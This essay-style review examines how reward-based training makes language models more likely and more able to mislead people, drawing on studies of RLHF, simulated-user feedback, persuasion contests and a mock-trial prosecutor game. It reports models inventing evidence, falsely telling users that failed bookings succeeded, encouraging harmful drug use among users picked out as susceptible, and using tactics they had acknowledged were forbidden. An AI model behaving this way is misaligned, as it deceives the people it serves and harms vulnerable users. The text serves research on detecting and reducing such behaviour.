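A short instruction to deceive can't teach a model how to deceive, so a model that then does it well must already have had the ability. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models misled their partners more in a bargaining game when told to be deceptive. Similarly, one example of a well-played game tripled o1-preview's success in MindGames. Hahm and colleagues brought out the hidden habits in 45% to 56% of answers with a prompt that asked only for the other habit.

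Prompting doesn't always bring out a skill the model has, and sometimes the model lacks the skill. When researchers made GPT-4o ask more questions in MindGames, it won no more often. A model in that position needs practice or a better method, which training on results can provide.

### How reward picks out a tactic

The simplest version of training on results has four steps. The model writes many replies, someone or something scores them, the training procedure discards the failures, and the model trains on the replies that succeeded. If a model uses several tactics, the share of replies using each one changes roughly like this:

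new share = old share × success rate / average success rate

Suppose a model writes sales pitches. At first, 70% are accurate summaries, 25% are exaggerated, and 5% contain invented evidence. Customers buy after 20% of the accurate pitches, 30% of the exaggerated ones, and 60% of those with invented evidence.

| Tactic | At the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
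| Accurate summary | 70% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| Exaggeration | 25% | 31% | 29% | 13% |
| Invented evidence | 5% | 12% | 47% | 82% |

The score here depends only on whether a customer bought something, and nobody has asked the model to lie. Real training methods are more complicated, partly because making one reply more likely also makes similar replies more likely, but they favour successful tactics in much the same way.

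Rewards can't reinforce a tactic the model never tries, however well it would have worked. The text a model was trained on can therefore matter a great deal, because it may lead the model to try a tactic for the first time. Berglund and colleagues tested this with two copies of LLaMA-7B trained on nearly the same text, except that only one copy's text described Pangolin as answering in German. Both copies then had to write film reviews as Pangolin. They received up to 1 point for a positive review, plus 10 points if the review was in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned neither rule.

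The copy that hadn't read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and ended with an average reward of 0.95. The other copy was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. It later tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too, so it had needed the description only to discover the bonus.

This comes closest to directly testing the strongest sceptical claim, that textual knowledge makes no difference to what a model can do, whatever developers add. The claim is false for this very simple trick. To check whether it is also false for persuasion, researchers could add a reward for good prices to the haggling test proposed earlier.

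### Rewarding approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work as correct.

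| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, rewarded by judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. Before training, they already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsense, and they sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending another. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence, including fake statistics, was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried.

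In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the models better at misleading people, not just more likely to try. Researchers could test whether training added this ability or brought out one the models already had by having the original model write many defences of the same wrong answer and showing people the best one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less, so the imperfect reward caused the effect, not reinforcement learning itself.

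Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather.

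In another task, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in their background, and could do so even when the text didn't call the first group gullible.

The model could surely write an encouraging message before this training, so the training mostly made it more likely to do so. Picking out the users who would reward such a message is closer to a context-sensitive skill. Asking the original model to sort the same users would show whether that ability was new. None of the users were real, and the vulnerable ones may have been easier to recognise than real vulnerable people.

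### Sales, votes and convictions

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used almost exactly the procedure in the sales example. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of these, and the models trained on the winning messages. The table gives results for a version in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

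| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Misleading" here means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The rate fell in one of the six cases.

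Lying can't explain most of the models' success either. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, 5.9 percentage points above chance, but misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, lying would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Training made the model slightly more likely to mislead and, separately, made its pitches more appealing. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

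*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from a later experiment, a game based on criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small model plays the prosecutor and sends three messages to a larger model playing a juror. The prosecutor may use only the evidence it receives and is rewarded mainly for increasing the juror's stated probability of convicting. With a stubborn juror, whose probability starts at 0.10, training raised the average increase from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another, out of a possible 0.90.

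Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, about an 1804 killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported a phantom that night, which the evidence didn't establish. The models also told jurors outright to update their beliefs, which might work less well on a person. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented claims.

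Some of the inventions weren't deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models often said yes, and training made them worse at spotting the same false claims. A prosecutor that can't tell evidence from invention is dangerous but isn't showing much skill at deception. In other cases, the models acknowledged in their written reasoning that a tactic was forbidden but used it anyway. That is also a gap between knowing and doing, though here it made the model more manipulative.

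The large increase in the juror's belief suggests that training made the models more skilled, not just more inclined to manipulate. However, they may have learned only to exploit the weaknesses of one artificial juror. The earlier finding that post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive is better evidence that training helps models persuade people.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

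Researchers who study reasoning test whether training added an ability or uncovered an existing one by giving the original model many attempts. If the original catches up with the trained model when both have many attempts, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that this often happens, and that base models can already check their work and go back after a mistake. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model had become more consistent and tried fewer approaches.

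Other results suggest that training can create new abilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent did better with two attempts after training than the original model did with sixteen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting the training to each model's limits raised average success within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models.

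Whether training has taught a model a new skill or made an existing one more reliable depends partly on how many attempts one allows. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training raised the probability of a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, and counts this as learning something new. But a model with a 0.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 64 attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.995^64), and in 256 attempts 72% of the time.

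For manipulation, the distinction may matter less than in mathematics. A victim who sees through the first message won't give the model another 255 attempts, so a model that becomes reliable on its first attempt is far more dangerous, even if it could already succeed occasionally.

The same experiment suggests why long deceptions might be hard to learn from results. The rare behaviour became common when the model was rewarded for each correct step, but when it was rewarded only for complete success it learned nothing, because it almost never succeeded. A confidence trick that takes three weeks to succeed would likewise give no reward until the end, unless somebody also scored the earlier stages. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful conduct compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training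 and expect better methods to produce a larger increase.

### Habits that spread and training that reverses them

Models can carry what they learn from reward into other tasks. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits often carried over from one kind of conversation to another. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on Old Bailey cases also made more things up when selling houses or giving nutrition advice. But a habit of making things up can spread more easily than skill, because a model can make a false claim about a house without understanding why its last false claim worked.

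Ordinary post-training can push in either direction. Abdulhai and colleagues compared base Llama 3.1 models with versions trained to follow instructions, on the same 0 to 1 scale of false beliefs.

| Task | 8B, base | 8B, instruction-trained | 70B, base | 70B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
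| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Instruction training made the models more misleading only when they were selling a house, where hiding a fault helps the seller. The researchers then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to penalise the 8B base model for leaving the buyer with false beliefs. Its score for misleading the buyer fell to 0.11, 77.6% below the instruction-trained version's 0.49, but its success at the task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Wei and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. Penalties cut their prosecutors' use of dishonest and coercive tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors gained much less persuasive power from training.

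These results show that developers can train a model to mislead people less, though it then performs somewhat worse. The model may still be able to mislead people as well as before. To test that, researchers would have to tell the retrained seller to deceive the buyer and see whether its score went back up.
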